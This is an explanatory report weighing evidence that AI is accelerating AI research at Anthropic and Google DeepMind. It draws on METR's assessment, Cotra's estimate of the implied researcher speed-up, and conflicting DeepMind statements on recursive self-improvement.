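If AI has begun to speed up AI research, dates extrapolated from past trends will be too late. Anthropic let METR study this using internal data and interviews with staff. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

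Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The case for continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, and then progress at the old rate.

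If progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If each contributes half and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
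2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need chips. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same chips takes 3² = 9 times as much work, and doubling it takes four times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, which seems to fit. But in May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence, because the sample was small and people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. The second step also depends on a simple economic formula that nobody has tested at a tenfold increase in work. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the redacted evidence, calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

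Cotra also argues that the speed-up could compound, because better AI would accelerate the research that produces better AI. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But people would become the bottleneck unless AI first took over the parts of research it now does badly, such as choosing what to study. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain.

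In October, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal index of AI ability had kept rising at a steady rate (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

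On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, as calling recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since AI could do a large share of the work without changing the overall pace, just as a factory can replace workers with machines without making more cars. The lab may also have sped up after October. Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than the index because it was an opinion given in an interview, while the October report gave measurements.
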